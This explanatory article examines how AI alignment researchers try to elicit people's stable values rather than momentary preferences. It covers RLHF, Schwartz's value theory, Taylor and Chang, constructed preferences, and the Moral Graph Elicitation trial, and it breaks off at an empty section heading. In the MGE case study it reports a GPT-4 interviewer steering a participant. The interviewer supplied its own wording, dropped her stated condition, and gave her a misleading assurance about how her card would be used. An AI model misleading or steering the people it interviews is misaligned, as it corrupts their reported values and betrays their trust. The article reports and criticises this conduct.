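# Eliciting people's stable values rather than momentary preferences for AI alignment

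## Why AI developers ask about values and not only preferences

AI alignment means making AI systems act in keeping with what people want or value. Developers of chat assistants do much of this by asking people which of a model's answers they prefer, then training the model to produce more answers like those. Critics have long objected that these preferences are a poor record of what people care about, and several research groups now try to ask people about that more directly.

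Suppose a father asks an assistant late on a weeknight to help him stay awake until he finishes a video game. He has two small children who get up at six, and on most days he would say that being rested and patient with them matters a great deal to him. His wish to keep playing is a momentary preference, something a person chooses, asks for or approves of at one time, which mood, framing or tiredness may have shaped. Finishing the game is a goal, a state of affairs he can reach and then be done with. If he has told himself "no screens after midnight", that is a rule, which he can keep without thinking about what it is for. Being a patient parent is a stable value, because he cares about it for its own sake, uses it to judge options that have nothing to do with games (a late shift, a third beer), and would presumably stand by it next week if asked in different words.

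Nobody can tell from the request alone whether the assistant should send him to bed. He may be playing with a brother who lives abroad, on the one evening they are both free, in which case the late night also serves something he values.

### Training on comparisons and on written principles

The best-known technique for tuning language models is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers have a model produce two or more answers to the same prompt, and people, usually paid labellers, mark which is better. The developers use many of these judgments to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers, with higher scores for those labellers would prefer. They then adjust the language model by trial and error until its answers score highly. A later variant, direct preference optimization, skips the reward model and tunes the language model directly on the comparisons.

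Getting from marks to numbers takes an assumption about how people choose. The most common one, as Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, explain, is Boltzmann rationality: the probability of a choice is proportional to the exponential of its expected utility, where utility is a number standing for how much the person wants the outcome. For two answers A and B this works out as

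P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β[U(A) − U(B)]))

where U is utility and β is a measure of how consistently the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choice is a coin toss. As β grows, the person almost always picks the answer with the higher utility. With β at 1 and a gap of one unit, A wins about 73% of the time. Training runs the formula backwards, from the observed wins to the size of the gap.

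The formula allows for mistakes, but only random ones. If tired people favour whichever answer helps them stay up, that bias will not average out over thousands of comparisons, and the reward model will learn it as utility. Psychologists have documented many such systematic errors. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list framing effects, anchoring and loss aversion among them.

Constitutional AI replaces much of the human labelling in RLHF with a document. Developers write down principles, and a language model uses them to generate comparisons, which serve the same purpose in training as the labellers' ratings. The ratings and the document are both alignment targets. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) defines an alignment target as "a data structure that can be turned into an objective function", which training then approximately optimizes.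 The paper proposes using a moral graph, a network of values linked by people's judgements of which value is wiser.

Anyone can read a written principle, unlike a reward model. But according to Klingefjord and colleagues, principles tend to be vague, and when several apply to one answer, nothing settles which takes priority. A public exercise in writing such principles produced the statements that an AI "should be fun" and "should always do the right thing". Neither helps much in deciding how to answer the father. A principle of respecting users' choices and a principle of caring for their well-being would conflict over his request. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) extend this criticism to prompts and to OpenAI's published specification for its models. They call the whole approach "values-as-text", meaning that it treats values as strings of words, with no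 commitment to what a value is or how one value relates to another.

Klingefjord and colleagues concede that a vague instruction could work, because a capable model may already interpret "good" or "wise" correctly in a given context. They still worry that nobody could then inspect which values the model was applying, or check that those values were better than the average of its training data.

### What a quick comparison leaves out

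A comparison records that one option beat another, but not why. Edelman and colleagues give the example of someone who puts career ahead of relationships. The choice looks the same whether ambition or social pressure motivated it. Impulse purchases, addictions and passing fads count the same in the data as things people cherish. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) makes a similar point about clicks, which may neither benefit a person nor reflect their values. If the father had five seconds to choose between a reply with tips for staying alert and one suggesting that he save the game and stop, he might well pick the tips. The data would then record one win for staying alert and nothing about the children.

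This criticism has two limits. In RLHF as laboratories have usually run it, the labellers are not the users. They judge how well an answer follows an instruction, or how harmless it is, so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard their ratings as applications of a standard and hardly as personal preferences. On that reading, the worry about momentary wishes applies most to signals from users themselves, such as clicks. They also accept that comparisons work well enough in narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are willing to trade cost against quality and have a settled idea of how much of one they would give up for the other.

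### From instructions to values

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) brought a systematic distinction between preferences and values into the alignment debate. Gabriel, a researcher at DeepMind, separated six things an AI system could follow: a person's instructions, their intentions, the preferences their behaviour reveals, the preferences they would have if rational and informed, their interests, and values. An AI that follows instructions literally can give people what they asked for but did not want, as happened to King Midas. Revealed preferences are also a flawed guide because people want things that harm them, have preferences (some of them malicious) about how others should live, and adapt their wants to what they think they can get, so someone with few opportunities may ask for little. Correcting for missing information solves only part of the problem.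 A father who has misjudged how tired he will be would choose differently once informed, but a fully informed person can still want something destructive. Gabriel used "values" to mean what the AI morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines it, which is broader than one person's stable values.

Four years later, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues disputed the premise that preferences adequately represent values. They argue that people construct preferences from their values and reasons. People evaluate options by several separate standards, weigh those standards against each other as far as they can, and then decide. A system that has learned only the final ranking has little basis for predicting what a person would endorse in an unfamiliar situation. Sometimes no complete ranking exists, because the standards can't all be weighed on one scale. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning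 a general assistant with the norms of a good assistant, which the affected parties would negotiate. Such an assistant would recognize that a person's values can take priority over an immediate request, but would still leave hard choices to the person.

In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on value alignment. They found that 79% did not define or describe what they meant by values, and that 82% used preferences as a stand-in. The sample favors papers that use preferences, because they drew it from papers citing four well-known works, most of which concern learning from human feedback. Their finding that 53% of the papers treated values as static is less reliable, because the annotators agreed on that question only 51% of the time, compared with about 86% on whether a paper relied on preferences or principles.

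What people say and what they do often differ. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, uses this attitude-behaviour gap to argue against preference data. People's choices may not reflect their values, because circumstances may have prevented them from acting on what they care about or one value may have given way to another. But the gap also makes interviews about values less reliable. A father who says he is devoted to rested mornings and stays up late every night may be sincere, but his statement is a doubtful guide to how he lives.

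### Schwartz's circle and its questionnaire

To find out whether a conversation has changed someone's values, researchers need to use the same measure before and after it. Later studies of AI conversations have borrowed one from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who treats values as goals that apply across situations, differ in importance and serve as guiding principles. He arranges them in a circle, where one action can serve neighbouring values, such as hedonism and stimulation, while values on opposite sides, such as stimulation and security, usually conflict. Where to divide the circle is a matter of convenience. Schwartz's original 1992 theory divided it into ten values, and the refined version divides it into nineteen, which fall broadly into four higher-order groups.

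| Higher-order group | Main concern | Values from the original ten |
|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | The welfare of other people and of nature | Benevolence, universalism |
| Conservation | Order, self-restraint, preserving the past | Conformity, tradition, security |
| Self-enhancement | One's own success and control over others | Achievement, power |
| Openness to change | Independence, novelty, challenge | Self-direction, stimulation |

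Hedonism, the tenth value, lies on the border between openness to change and self-enhancement. In the father's evening, hedonism, perhaps along with some achievement, conflicts with benevolence towards his family.

The Revised Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ-RR) consists of 57 one-sentence portraits of other people, three for each of nineteen values. A portrait for hedonism might read "It is important to her to have a good time". Respondents rate how similar the person is to themselves, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). The word "values" never appears, because people may recognize what they care about in a description without having put it into words. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) reports that nine in ten respondents finish within eight minutes.

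Raw ratings mislead because some people give high marks to nearly everything. Suppose one respondent gives the portraits of caring for family and friends an average of 5, and averages 5.2 over the whole questionnaire. Another gives them a 4 but averages only 3.1 overall. Judged by raw scores, the first seems to care more. Subtracting each person's own mean, a step called centring, gives −0.2 for the first and +0.9 for the second, so caring ranks higher among the second respondent's concerns. Schwartz favours relative scores because behaviour depends on trade-offs between values, and even a person who rates everything at 6 has to choose. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) describes a drawback of centring. Centred scores sum to roughly zero, so a rise in one pushes others down. Someone's centred score for conservation may therefore fall because they have come to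 care more about something else, even if they care about conservation as much as before.

A measure of people's values has to pass two standard tests, reliability and validity. It is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what its makers say it measures. An interviewer who steered every parent towards "family" would get reliable answers, but they would not be a valid record of what each parent cares about.

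*Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups* (Schwartz and Cieciuch, 2021) is the largest check of the PVQ-RR, with 53,472 respondents and 32 language versions. Fifteen of the nineteen values passed the paper's reliability threshold in the vast majority of groups, and two more did so in most. The values also fell in the predicted order around the circle across groups, which is evidence of validity. But the reliability statistic, Cronbach's alpha, measures how closely the portraits for one value agree within a single sitting, so it cannot show whether a respondent would answer the same way a month later.

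Rahman and colleagues distinguish a person's broad hierarchy of values, which generally shifts over years, from the priorities active during a particular judgement, which respond to context. One questionnaire gives a person's value priorities, the relative importance they assign to different values at the time. These may mix the two, which is a serious limit for anyone looking for stable values.

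### Three ways of asking, and two tests

Researchers have tried three broad approaches to eliciting values rather than momentary preferences. In a structured interview, a chatbot asks about a particular choice and records what the person paid attention to when making it. It might ask the father to recall an evening when he was glad he had stopped playing, and what he had noticed that night. Reflective dialogue is less structured. A system asks questions meant to help a person work out what matters to them, and the result may be a clearer decision with no formal record. In the third approach, without any special conversation, software infers values from user memory, the notes or summaries that an assistant keeps from past chats. The father may have mentioned his children's mornings forty times in those chats and the game twice.

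For each approach, we need to know whether it separates stable values from passing wants and how open it is to steering. If it separates them, the father's answer late at night should resemble the one he gives on a Sunday afternoon to a differently worded question. Steering is a change in the reported value that comes from the interviewer, the wording or the system rather than from the person's own reasons. A stable answer may still be a product of steering, since a steered answer can last. Steering is also hard to distinguish from help. Asking "How do you want tomorrow morning to go?" may remind the father of something he cares about, or it may only let him know which answer the assistant expects.

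## Philosophical accounts of what an interview could find

Anyone who interviews people about their values assumes that those people have something to report. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about how much. Some think people already have an often muddled sense of what matters to them, which good questions can clarify. Others think people mostly construct their answers when asked, from whatever the question brings to mind.

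### Judging one's own wants

The interview methods draw most on the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor's idea of strong evaluation. *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades* traces the term to Taylor's 1976 paper "Responsibility for Self", which he later revised as "What Is Human Agency?".

People evaluate weakly when they choose by what they happen to want more, or by what is convenient. Someone deciding between a holiday in the mountains and one by the sea doesn't have to think either wish is better. In strong evaluation, people judge their wants as nobler or baser. A woman who holds back a spiteful remark because she thinks spite is contemptible would think so even if the remark had no consequences for her. Taylor pointed out that people can make the same decision in either way. A man may refuse cake because the extra weight would spoil other pleasures, which is weak evaluation, or because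 he finds it undignified to be ruled by his appetite, which is strong evaluation.

Either motive could lead him to refuse, or to give a first reason such as "I'm trying to lose weight", so an interviewer learns little from these responses alone. The interviewer would learn more by asking what he would think of himself if he gave in.

Klingefjord and colleagues condense Taylor's idea into a definition of values they can use in a chatbot interview: "criteria, used in choice, which are not merely instrumental". Their example is choosing a restaurant for catching up with a dear friend. The restaurant has to be open and should be intimate enough for a real conversation, but only the second criterion shows what the person cherishes. They admit that the line between intrinsic and instrumental criteria is vague, and they leave it to others to defend. They have the interviewer ask about choices that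 people see as bearing on their character, in order to keep Taylor's contrast between higher and lower.

Taylor also thought people could learn about their values, and he called such learning an epistemic gain. Suppose a mother used to prize obedience in her son and now cares that he can judge danger for himself. If she can say what she had missed (that she wanted obedience only to keep him safe), the change is a gain by her own judgment, and recognizing it doesn't require an ultimate standard of good parenting. An interviewer has to ask about the past as well as the present to detect such changes.

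### Values that conflict, and values that do not fit

A list of someone's values, even a ranked one, is not enough to predict what they will do when two of them conflict. Suppose a friend asks what you think of her first novel, and honesty conflicts with tact. Most people would tell her about an embarrassing factual error before the book went to print, but would keep quiet about a dull chapter once it was on sale. The philosopher Ruth Chang explains this by a further value, which she calls more comprehensive. It contains both honesty and tact and determines how much each counts in a given case, and it may not have a name. Edelman and colleagues suggest that for honesty and tact it could be respect for the person one is talking to.

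An interviewer who accepts Chang's account would describe several cases in which the same two values conflict but the outcomes differ, and ask what made the difference. Klingefjord and colleagues use both philosophers' ideas in their definition of wisdom. They call one value wiser than another in a given context if a person who has learned to choose by the first no longer needs the second there, either because the first clarifies what was important about the second or because it balances that against other concerns.

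Chang also holds that some options are "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they are not equal. A standard test is to improve one of them slightly. Suppose someone cannot choose between a job in teaching and one in law. If the two were equal, an extra hundred pounds a year for the law job should decide it, but it usually doesn't. Forcing such a person to rank the jobs would record a preference they do not have.

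In *Well-Being as Value Fulfillment* (2018), the American philosopher Valerie Tiberius argues that people's lives go well to the extent that they fulfil their values over time, provided that those values suit them. In her account, valuing something involves emotion, motivation and judgement together. People who value music are moved by it, seek it out and think it worth their time. But a law student may sincerely judge that a legal career matters more than anything, and name law as his most important value, while dreading every day of it. Tiberius's theory gives an interviewer reason to also ask him what he looks forward to and what he does when nobody expects anything of him. It implies that no single conversation could settle the matter, since he can find out only by trying to live by a value whether it suits his emotions and whether he can fulfil it along with his others.

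### The case that little is there

*Knowing What You Want* (1980), by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff with Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, describes "an article of faith" among researchers who study judgements of value: that people have reasonably well-defined opinions about what is desirable, so careful questioning is a neutral way to elicit them. Earlier experiments by Lichtenstein and Slovic had given grounds to doubt this.

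*The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) describes an experiment on the floor of the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas, using chips worth 25 cents. One bet gave 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips and one chance of losing 24. The other gave 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips and 10 of losing 5. Each bet wins nine chips on average. Gamblers first chose the bet they would rather play, and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. They chose the two bets about equally often, yet 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet put a higher price on the other.

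The likely reason is that people setting a price start from the amount they could win and don't adjust it down far enough, while people choosing between bets look mainly at the odds. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding. They listed thirteen objections, including that participants may have behaved oddly because the experimenters were psychologists, and designed a study to address them, but the reversals remained. Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman later found that only a tenth of reversals came from people having circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. In the other nine-tenths, people gave different answers to two questions that should have been equivalent.

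Slovic also describes an experiment on something closer to what people live by than casino bets. Participants chose between improved air quality and an upgraded computer, and separately put a cash value on each. In 41% of cases they chose the air but gave the computer the higher price. Slovic's explanation is that choosing makes people look for reasons, and there are nobler reasons for wanting clean air, while a computer brings shop prices to mind. This is a difficulty for interviews in Taylor's manner, which ask what is noble and what is base. People would presumably answer "clean air" most of the time, and we cannot tell from the experiment whether that answer is truer or only more presentable.

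Slovic borrows a joke about three baseball umpires to set out the possible views of preferences. One calls the pitches as he sees them, and another calls them as they are. The third says "They ain't nothing till I call them", and Slovic thinks the evidence fits the third umpire best.

Fischhoff took a less extreme position in his 1991 paper "Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?", which describes a range of views. At one end, people already have articulated values for whatever a researcher may ask about, and the researcher's job is to ask clearly. At the other end, people have only a few basic values and must work out an answer to each specific question from those. Most people will have ready answers to some questions and not to others, and they are more likely to have one when the matter is familiar and simple and they have lived with the consequences.

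By that standard, the father from the previous section, up late with his video game, should have a fairly settled view about being tired in front of his children, because he has been through it often. He is much less likely to have one about how a chatbot should advise a stranger on an abortion, which is the kind of question that researchers who want an alignment target tend to ask. A researcher who misplaces a question on Fischhoff's range by expecting ready-made values will collect exact answers that mean very little, while one who wrongly expects only basic values may talk people out of a view they had already thought through.

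Working out an answer takes several steps, and each can go wrong. *Cognitive Processes in Stated Preference Methods* (2006), also by Fischhoff, distinguishes four: settling what the question is, understanding its terms, deriving a value for that question from more basic ones, and expressing the result in public. People look for cues as they do this, and Fischhoff warns in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values* (2006) that those cues can be helpful, indifferent or manipulative. An AI interviewer could supply all three kinds in a single conversation.

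*Recognizing difficult trade-offs*, a survey of about 800 patients in family practices, gives some idea of how people respond when they have basic values but haven't worked out how to reconcile them. The median rating was 10 out of 10 both for living as long as possible and for being comfortable and suffering as little as possible, which often conflict at the end of life. If patients had been thinking of this conflict, those who rated one higher should have rated the other lower, but the correlation was weak. The ratings also had little to do with which treatment patients said they would want. The problem is partly that the scale let patients give full marks to everything. Still, the results look much as one would expect if patients sincerely held both values but lacked the more comprehensive one that Chang describes.

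The evidence for construction has limits, too. Experimenters eventually eliminated preference reversals in markets where people made the same kind of decision repeatedly, saw the results and paid heavily for inconsistency. Practice may have shown those people what they wanted, or it may just have taught them to be consistent. *In Search of Value Literacy* (Satterfield, 2001) blames the questions for not giving people the opportunity to express their values. Most of these experiments also concern preferences between particular options, which people can construct on the spot from values they have held for years. Slovic seems to allow for this, since *Unstable values in lifesaving decisions* (2011), which he co-wrote, describes preferences as both constructed and a manifestation of a person's inherent values.

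### When describing a value changes it

Taylor did not believe in a neutral reading of people's values either. In a passage that Carrigan (2022) quotes, he contrasts describing a table as brown, which doesn't change the table, with putting a desire into words. A desire is often confused or half-formed, and finding words for it "does not leave its object unchanged", because the words shape the person's sense of what they want or hold important. For example, a man who feels restless at work will probably look for a new job if he decides, in conversation, to call the feeling boredom, but he might look for friends if he calls it loneliness.

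Taylor thought that people can deceive themselves, and that some descriptions are more faithful than others to what they had dimly felt. He differs from the third umpire here, but is close to the psychologists on the interviewer's part in the result. In *Valuing Environmental Resources* (1993), Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic discussed surveys that ask the public to put a price on wetlands or clean water. They wanted survey designers to see themselves "not as archaeologists, carefully uncovering what is there, but as architects", who help people build a value they can defend.

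If that is right, it is no longer obvious what a *stable* value is. *(Re)Conceptualising ‘good’ proxy decision-making for research*, which is about people who decide on behalf of patients, takes personal values to be at least minimally consistent and stable, and also affirmed as the person's own. An interview may lead someone to affirm a value that they would not have mentioned an hour earlier, so a value can be affirmed without being stable.

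On one reading, a value is stable if the interview leaves it unchanged. The interview succeeds if people give the same account of what matters to them before and after, whoever asks. This standard is demanding but easy to check, and it suits questions to which people have ready answers. But under it, the mother's discovery about obedience would count as a failure if she had made it during an interview, while a slogan that someone has repeated for twenty years without thinking about it would score well. The first measurement is also a problem, because asking people to state their values already makes them put those values into words. Schwartz's portraits partly avoid this, because respondents only have to recognize themselves in a description.

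The other reading allows the value to change during the interview, as long as the person later endorses the result for their own reasons. Suppose the father says at the start that he values relaxation, and by the end that he values having part of the day that nobody else has a claim on. The interview has succeeded if, a month later and without the interviewer present, he still thinks the second description is right and can say what the first one left out. The reasons are his own if they come from his experience and would still convince him once he knew how the interviewer chose the questions.

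This test suits Taylor and reflective dialogue much better, but as it stands it is too easy to pass. People can find reasons for almost anything, and they may have few to begin with. In the podcast episode *Values with Greg Maio*, the psychologist Greg Maio recalls being struck that people used a value such as equality to finish an argument but could rarely explain why they held it. If the father could give no reasons before the interview and gives fluent ones afterwards, he may have got them from the interviewer. Slovic allows that quite different justifications can be equally legitimate, as long as people have derived them thoughtfully. Two interviewers could then lead the same man to incompatible values, and he would sincerely endorse whichever one he reached.

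The philosopher Douglas MacLean, whose work Slovic discusses, saw the same danger in medicine. A doctor who explains the options to a patient also helps construct the patient's preferences. MacLean thought the doctor should do this knowingly and without dominating the patient, but he had no simple rule for how to do it.

Endorsement is the better standard for methods meant to help people think, because those methods are supposed to change people's thinking. But the standard should keep part of the stricter reading by requiring that a person reach roughly the same values even when interviewers ask in different ways. Those values may change during the conversation, as long as the interviewer does not determine the result. Experiments are needed to find out whether reflection tends to settle people's values or merely shift them.

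### Thick models of value

Edelman and colleagues argue that much depends on the format in which researchers record the answers. They propose "thick models of value", formats with rules for what can count as a value and how values relate to one another. They compare these rules to a grammar, which limits how people form sentences but not what they say. The name comes partly from a distinction between thin concepts such as "good" and thick ones such as "cruel", which both describe and judge an act.

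They make the same objection to utility functions as to single comparisons, that both leave out people's reasons. If a woman starts to value health above income, her utility function changes in the same way whether she learned something or an advertiser manipulated her. Economists have tried to fix this, for example by excluding choices people make while addicted, or by counting only what people would want if fully informed. But someone has to decide what counts as addiction and full information, and utility theory does not help with that.

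Free text can contain reasons, but like written principles, it is vague. An assistant instructed to be helpful cannot tell from that instruction whether to give a student the answers to a take-home exam. Text from a long conversation has a further problem, according to Edelman and colleagues, because a value the user thought of looks just like one the model suggested and the user accepted. Slogans are also ambiguous. "Family values" may signal political loyalty or summarize a considered view about child welfare.

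These formats can separate a value from a fleeting preference, so the claim that they cannot is a little too strong. Edelman and colleagues concede that a utility function could represent reasons if it distinguished an impractically large number of situations. Free text can also express the distinction, as in "I want to finish this level tonight, but I care more about not snapping at the children." But it doesn't require people to make the distinction or provide a way to check that they have.

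Edelman and colleagues describe four ways of adding such requirements, which designers can combine:

- Limit what a value can be about or how people may write it down. Klingefjord and colleagues do this with values cards, short records of what a person attends to when choosing.
- Tie each value to practice, so that it counts only if it came out of a moral situation someone faced or if people have accepted it as justifying an action.
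- Test whether it holds up from many points of view, as honesty tends to.
- Accept a new value only if it improves on an older one, for instance by correcting an omission. This is close to Taylor's epistemic gain.

The most serious objection to thick models is that they all build in a contested theory of what values are. Edelman and colleagues say that these models fix only the form of values and leave the content to people, but rules about form also exclude some content. They describe participants in an interview study who at first wanted a chatbot to tell a Christian girl considering an abortion not to have one, because the Bible says so. On reflection, these participants spoke of, for example, helping her consult trusted mentors with more life experience. Edelman and colleagues see this as finding the value underneath a preference. A believer who thinks scripture is binding, whether or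 not anybody finds it wise, could reply that the interviewer had replaced his value with a milder one. A format that records what people attend to when choosing has little room for a command they simply obey. People who think that only pleasure matters for its own sake would also object, since they regard honesty and courage as instrumental, and these would therefore fail the test.

Edelman and colleagues reasonably reply that no method is neutral. A researcher has to choose which of infinitely many comparisons to ask someone to make. To find out whether a person has integrity, the researcher has to ask about particular conflicts, such as whether to tell the truth when a lie would be kinder, and only someone who already has an idea of integrity would know to ask about those. Preference-based methods therefore also rely on a theory of value, though it is usually unstated.

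The reply gives a reason to state one's theory openly, so that critics can see it and try another, but it does not show that this theory is correct. The four approaches can also conflict. Edelman and colleagues say an interviewer should leave out acquiring wealth, for example, because it is only a means. Yet wealth is useful to people in all sorts of circumstances, so it might well pass the test of holding up from many points of view. Whether "being well off" appears among someone's values would then depend on which approach the designer had picked. Edelman and colleagues call the field "still mostly theoretical", with few working examples. They also list as an open question how to tell reliably whether an AI system that helps people think about their values is assisting them or subtly manipulating them.

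## The moral graph interview and its trial with 500 Americans

Moral Graph Elicitation, or MGE, turns Taylor's and Chang's ideas into an interview that a chatbot can run. Klingefjord and colleagues developed it with funding from OpenAI and tried it on 500 Americans in 2023. Each participant talked with a chatbot until it could write one of their values on a card. Participants then read short stories about people who had moved from the value on one card to the value on another, and said whether those people had become wiser. The answers link the cards into a moral graph, which developers could use as an alignment target.

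In the paper's notation, the process is a function:

MGE: (S, U) → (C, V, E)

Moral graph elicitation takes scenarios S and participants U, and produces contexts C, values V and arrows E. A scenario is a situation in which it is unclear how a model should behave, such as a hard question from a user. A context is a short phrase, written by a language model, that describes what is morally at stake in a scenario, such as "When advising someone in distress". Every arrow belongs to a context, so one value can rank above another in one context and below it in a different one.

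### From an opinion to a card

Participants picked one of three questions that somebody might ask ChatGPT. Klingefjord and colleagues deliberately chose divisive questions. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what to do. In another, a parent whose ten-year-old sits at his computer instead of doing homework asks how to make him behave. The third is a request to describe the weapons that the January 6th rioters used at the US Capitol. The chatbot, GPT-4 with a set of instructions, then asked them what ChatGPT should consider in its reply.

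In the Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, an October 2023 report on the trial, Edelman and Klingefjord argue that people agree more readily on what a reply should take into account than on what it should say. The wording also means a card records how a participant wants an assistant to treat a stranger, which may differ from the values the participant lives by. To try to reduce this difference, the chatbot asks about choices in the participant's own life.

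Few people can describe a value in the form the method needs. They tend to answer with a rule, a goal or a slogan, and the chatbot has to work back from there to what they pay attention to when choosing. This idea comes from research on how people search through options. They make many small decisions to keep or drop options, so what they look for reveals their criteria. Somebody deciding how to answer the girl might look for ways to comfort her, or for older people she could talk to. Each of these is an attentional policy, a criterion a person attends to when choosing. It is constitutive if the person sees attending to it as part of living well, not only as a means to something else. MGE defines a value as a set of constitutive attentional policies that people often use together in the same kind of choice.

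This format distinguishes between values that people describe with the same word. For example, three people who all say they value honesty would get different cards if they practiced it in different ways. One watches for doubts about her own methods and adjusts how firmly she speaks. Another looks for ways his words could mislead and rephrases them. The third notices whether what she is saying feels true in her body, and says it even when that is risky.

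The chatbot has four strategies for getting past a first answer. Suppose a participant says that the parent should take the computer away until the homework is done. The chatbot usually starts with similar choices, and asks what he pays attention to when he has to be firm with someone himself. If he sticks to his rule, it can ask what good the rule protects and what he looks at when he decides that the rule is right. If he has no answer, it asks about a time when he lived by this value and what he noticed then. If he can't think of one, it asks about role models. He may think of a grandmother who was strict without raising her voice, and the chatbot would ask what she would pay attention to here.

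Once the chatbot has some criteria, it is instructed to check that they are constitutive. "Whether the homework gets done" would presumably fail, since homework is a means to something else, while "moments when he is proud of finishing something hard" might pass. A second prompt then produces the card, with a title, a summary and the list of policies, and the participant can ask for changes until satisfied. In a talk on the method, Klingefjord and colleagues said that the policies were the important part and that listeners could ignore the title and summary, which are generated text. In the trial, 97% of participants got as far as a card.

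The card a participant sees may not have been written for them. The software first compares the new card's policies with those of cards in a shared pool, and uses a language model to check whether any of them could be the same value. To count as the same, two cards must, among other things, lead a person to attend to exactly the same things. If there is a match, the participant sees the existing card and says how well it fits. Merging cards this way left 85 values from 500 people. When the researchers later checked the merged cards with participants, 95% felt that theirs represented them well.

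### One participant, from slogan to card

Klingefjord and colleagues say that even participants who began with a slogan like "Abortion is murder" could produce a values card. Their example is a participant who wrote that the girl should do what Jesus would want, that life is sacred to God, and that she "would be committing murder". A language model rated this opening message the most ideological reply to the abortion question.

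The chatbot asked the participant about a time she had made a decision based on these values. She answered with the commandment against killing. When it asked again, she said she had once thought she was pregnant in college, when she was already a Christian. She would have had an abortion because she was "more concerned about" herself. Since then she had matured in her faith and changed her mind about being pro-choice. Looking back, she noticed how scared and worried she had been and that she had not fully considered the outcome. She also said she thinks about how others would feel.

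Asking her to compare two ready-made answers would not have brought out that story. After she told it, though, the chatbot supplied more and more of the content. It asked whether consulting the Bible made her feel more confident in her decisions and more aligned with her values, and she replied that it did, in almost the same words. The check for merely instrumental criteria is hard to find in this exchange, because asking whether the Bible helps her decide treats it as a means.

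The resulting card is titled "Religious Adherence", and its summary is an instruction for ChatGPT to help users adhere to their religious beliefs. The card lists four things to attend to, which are situations where those beliefs guide a decision, feelings of "loyalty and blessing" when following religious principles, actions that fit the beliefs, and the consequences of not adhering to them. She had mentioned neither loyalty nor blessing. If the software found a match in the pool, those words may come from somebody else's interview. The card omits her fear and her concern for how others would feel, which came from her own experience.

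She accepted the card only if the user is a Christian, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to keep to their faith would violate her own. The chatbot assured her that the card "wouldn't be used to guide interactions with all users". She said no again. It then asked whether the card was right for her own conversations with ChatGPT, and she answered, "Yes but only with fellow Christians." The chatbot thanked her for submitting her value, and the transcript shows no change to the card.

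The assurance was misleading, because the Meaning Alignment Institute wanted the graph to shape one model that people everywhere could consider wise. The participant stated her condition three times, but it doesn't appear on the card. This is steering, and we can see it only because the researchers published the conversation. We can't tell from one transcript how common it was.

In the finished graph, her card belongs to a branch about religion, where the winning card is "Faith-anchored personal growth". Under that card, ChatGPT would consider a user's personal relationship with their faith and the importance of their own conscience. Klingefjord and colleagues regard this as a further move away from ideology, but it also departs from the participant's own statement that the Bible gives guidance for just about any circumstance. They do not report what she thought of the winning card.

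### Stories about growing wiser

The cards alone don't settle which value should guide a reply, so the second half of MGE collects the arrows that link values to wiser ones. "Wiser" still means only that the new value clarifies the old one or balances it with other concerns. Because people find this hard to judge in the abstract, the researchers had them judge stories.

GPT-4 wrote the stories in the background as cards came in. One prompt grouped cards that might be wiser and less wise versions of each other. For a pair of cards, the model identified what both values were about, what a person moving to the second would have understood about the first, and how the attentional policies would change. It then wrote a short first-person story from these notes.

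The published example is a story linking "Inspiring Discipline" and "Igniting Curiosity", two cards from the parenting question that GPT-4 classed as being about achievement and personal growth. The narrator used to stick to routines and often felt exhausted and uninspired. After a chat with a friend about astronomy led to hours of happy research, the narrator realized that curiosity brings growth in a more enjoyable and sustainable way. Each participant saw three stories, which the software picked for their closeness to the participant's own card. Participants then said whether they thought the narrator had become wiser, answering yes, no or not sure.

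Participants agreed that moving from discipline to curiosity was a gain. When they compared curiosity with a third value, a healthy family environment, they found neither better. Klingefjord and colleagues call a move between these two values a shift in focus, because the person now cares about something else but doesn't understand the old value any better.

According to the 2024 paper, an arrow enters the graph if a majority agrees with it. The Meaning Alignment Institute's 2023 report described a stricter rule, which discarded an arrow if a substantial minority thought it should point the other way, or if the answers were widely spread between "wiser", "less wise", "unrelated" and "unsure". Only 2 of the 71 possible arrows with enough votes to consider failed because people disagreed about the direction. The 2024 graph has 100 arrows and one small loop, which the researchers left out when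 ranking the cards.

Each arrow can't have received many votes. If 500 people each judged three stories, they made 1,500 judgements. That is an average of 15 per arrow if every story led to an arrow, and fewer if some did not. When 15 people each toss a coin, nine or more get heads about 30% of the time, so a bare majority would be weak evidence of agreement. The rule about spread-out answers partly protects against mistaking chance for agreement.

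GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each move look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and collecting more votes would not correct for that. The narrator is tired before the change and delighted after it. One could just as easily write the opposite story, about a woman with a dozen half-finished hobbies who learns to keep a routine, and many readers would probably find that she had become wiser too. Klingefjord and colleagues report no test in which people judged the same two cards in stories written in both directions, so it is unclear how much of the agreement came from the values and how much from the storytelling.

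They acknowledge the model's influence and call it "an obvious drawback". They say more work is needed to find out how far a convincing story can sway people, and that in future they might use real stories of change from participants' chats. They defend the format by comparing it to deliberative democracy, in which people hear one another's reasons before they vote. About 70% of participants did say they had learned something about other people's values. But the reasons in the stories came from GPT-4, and only the cards came from other participants' interviews.

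### How the ranking works

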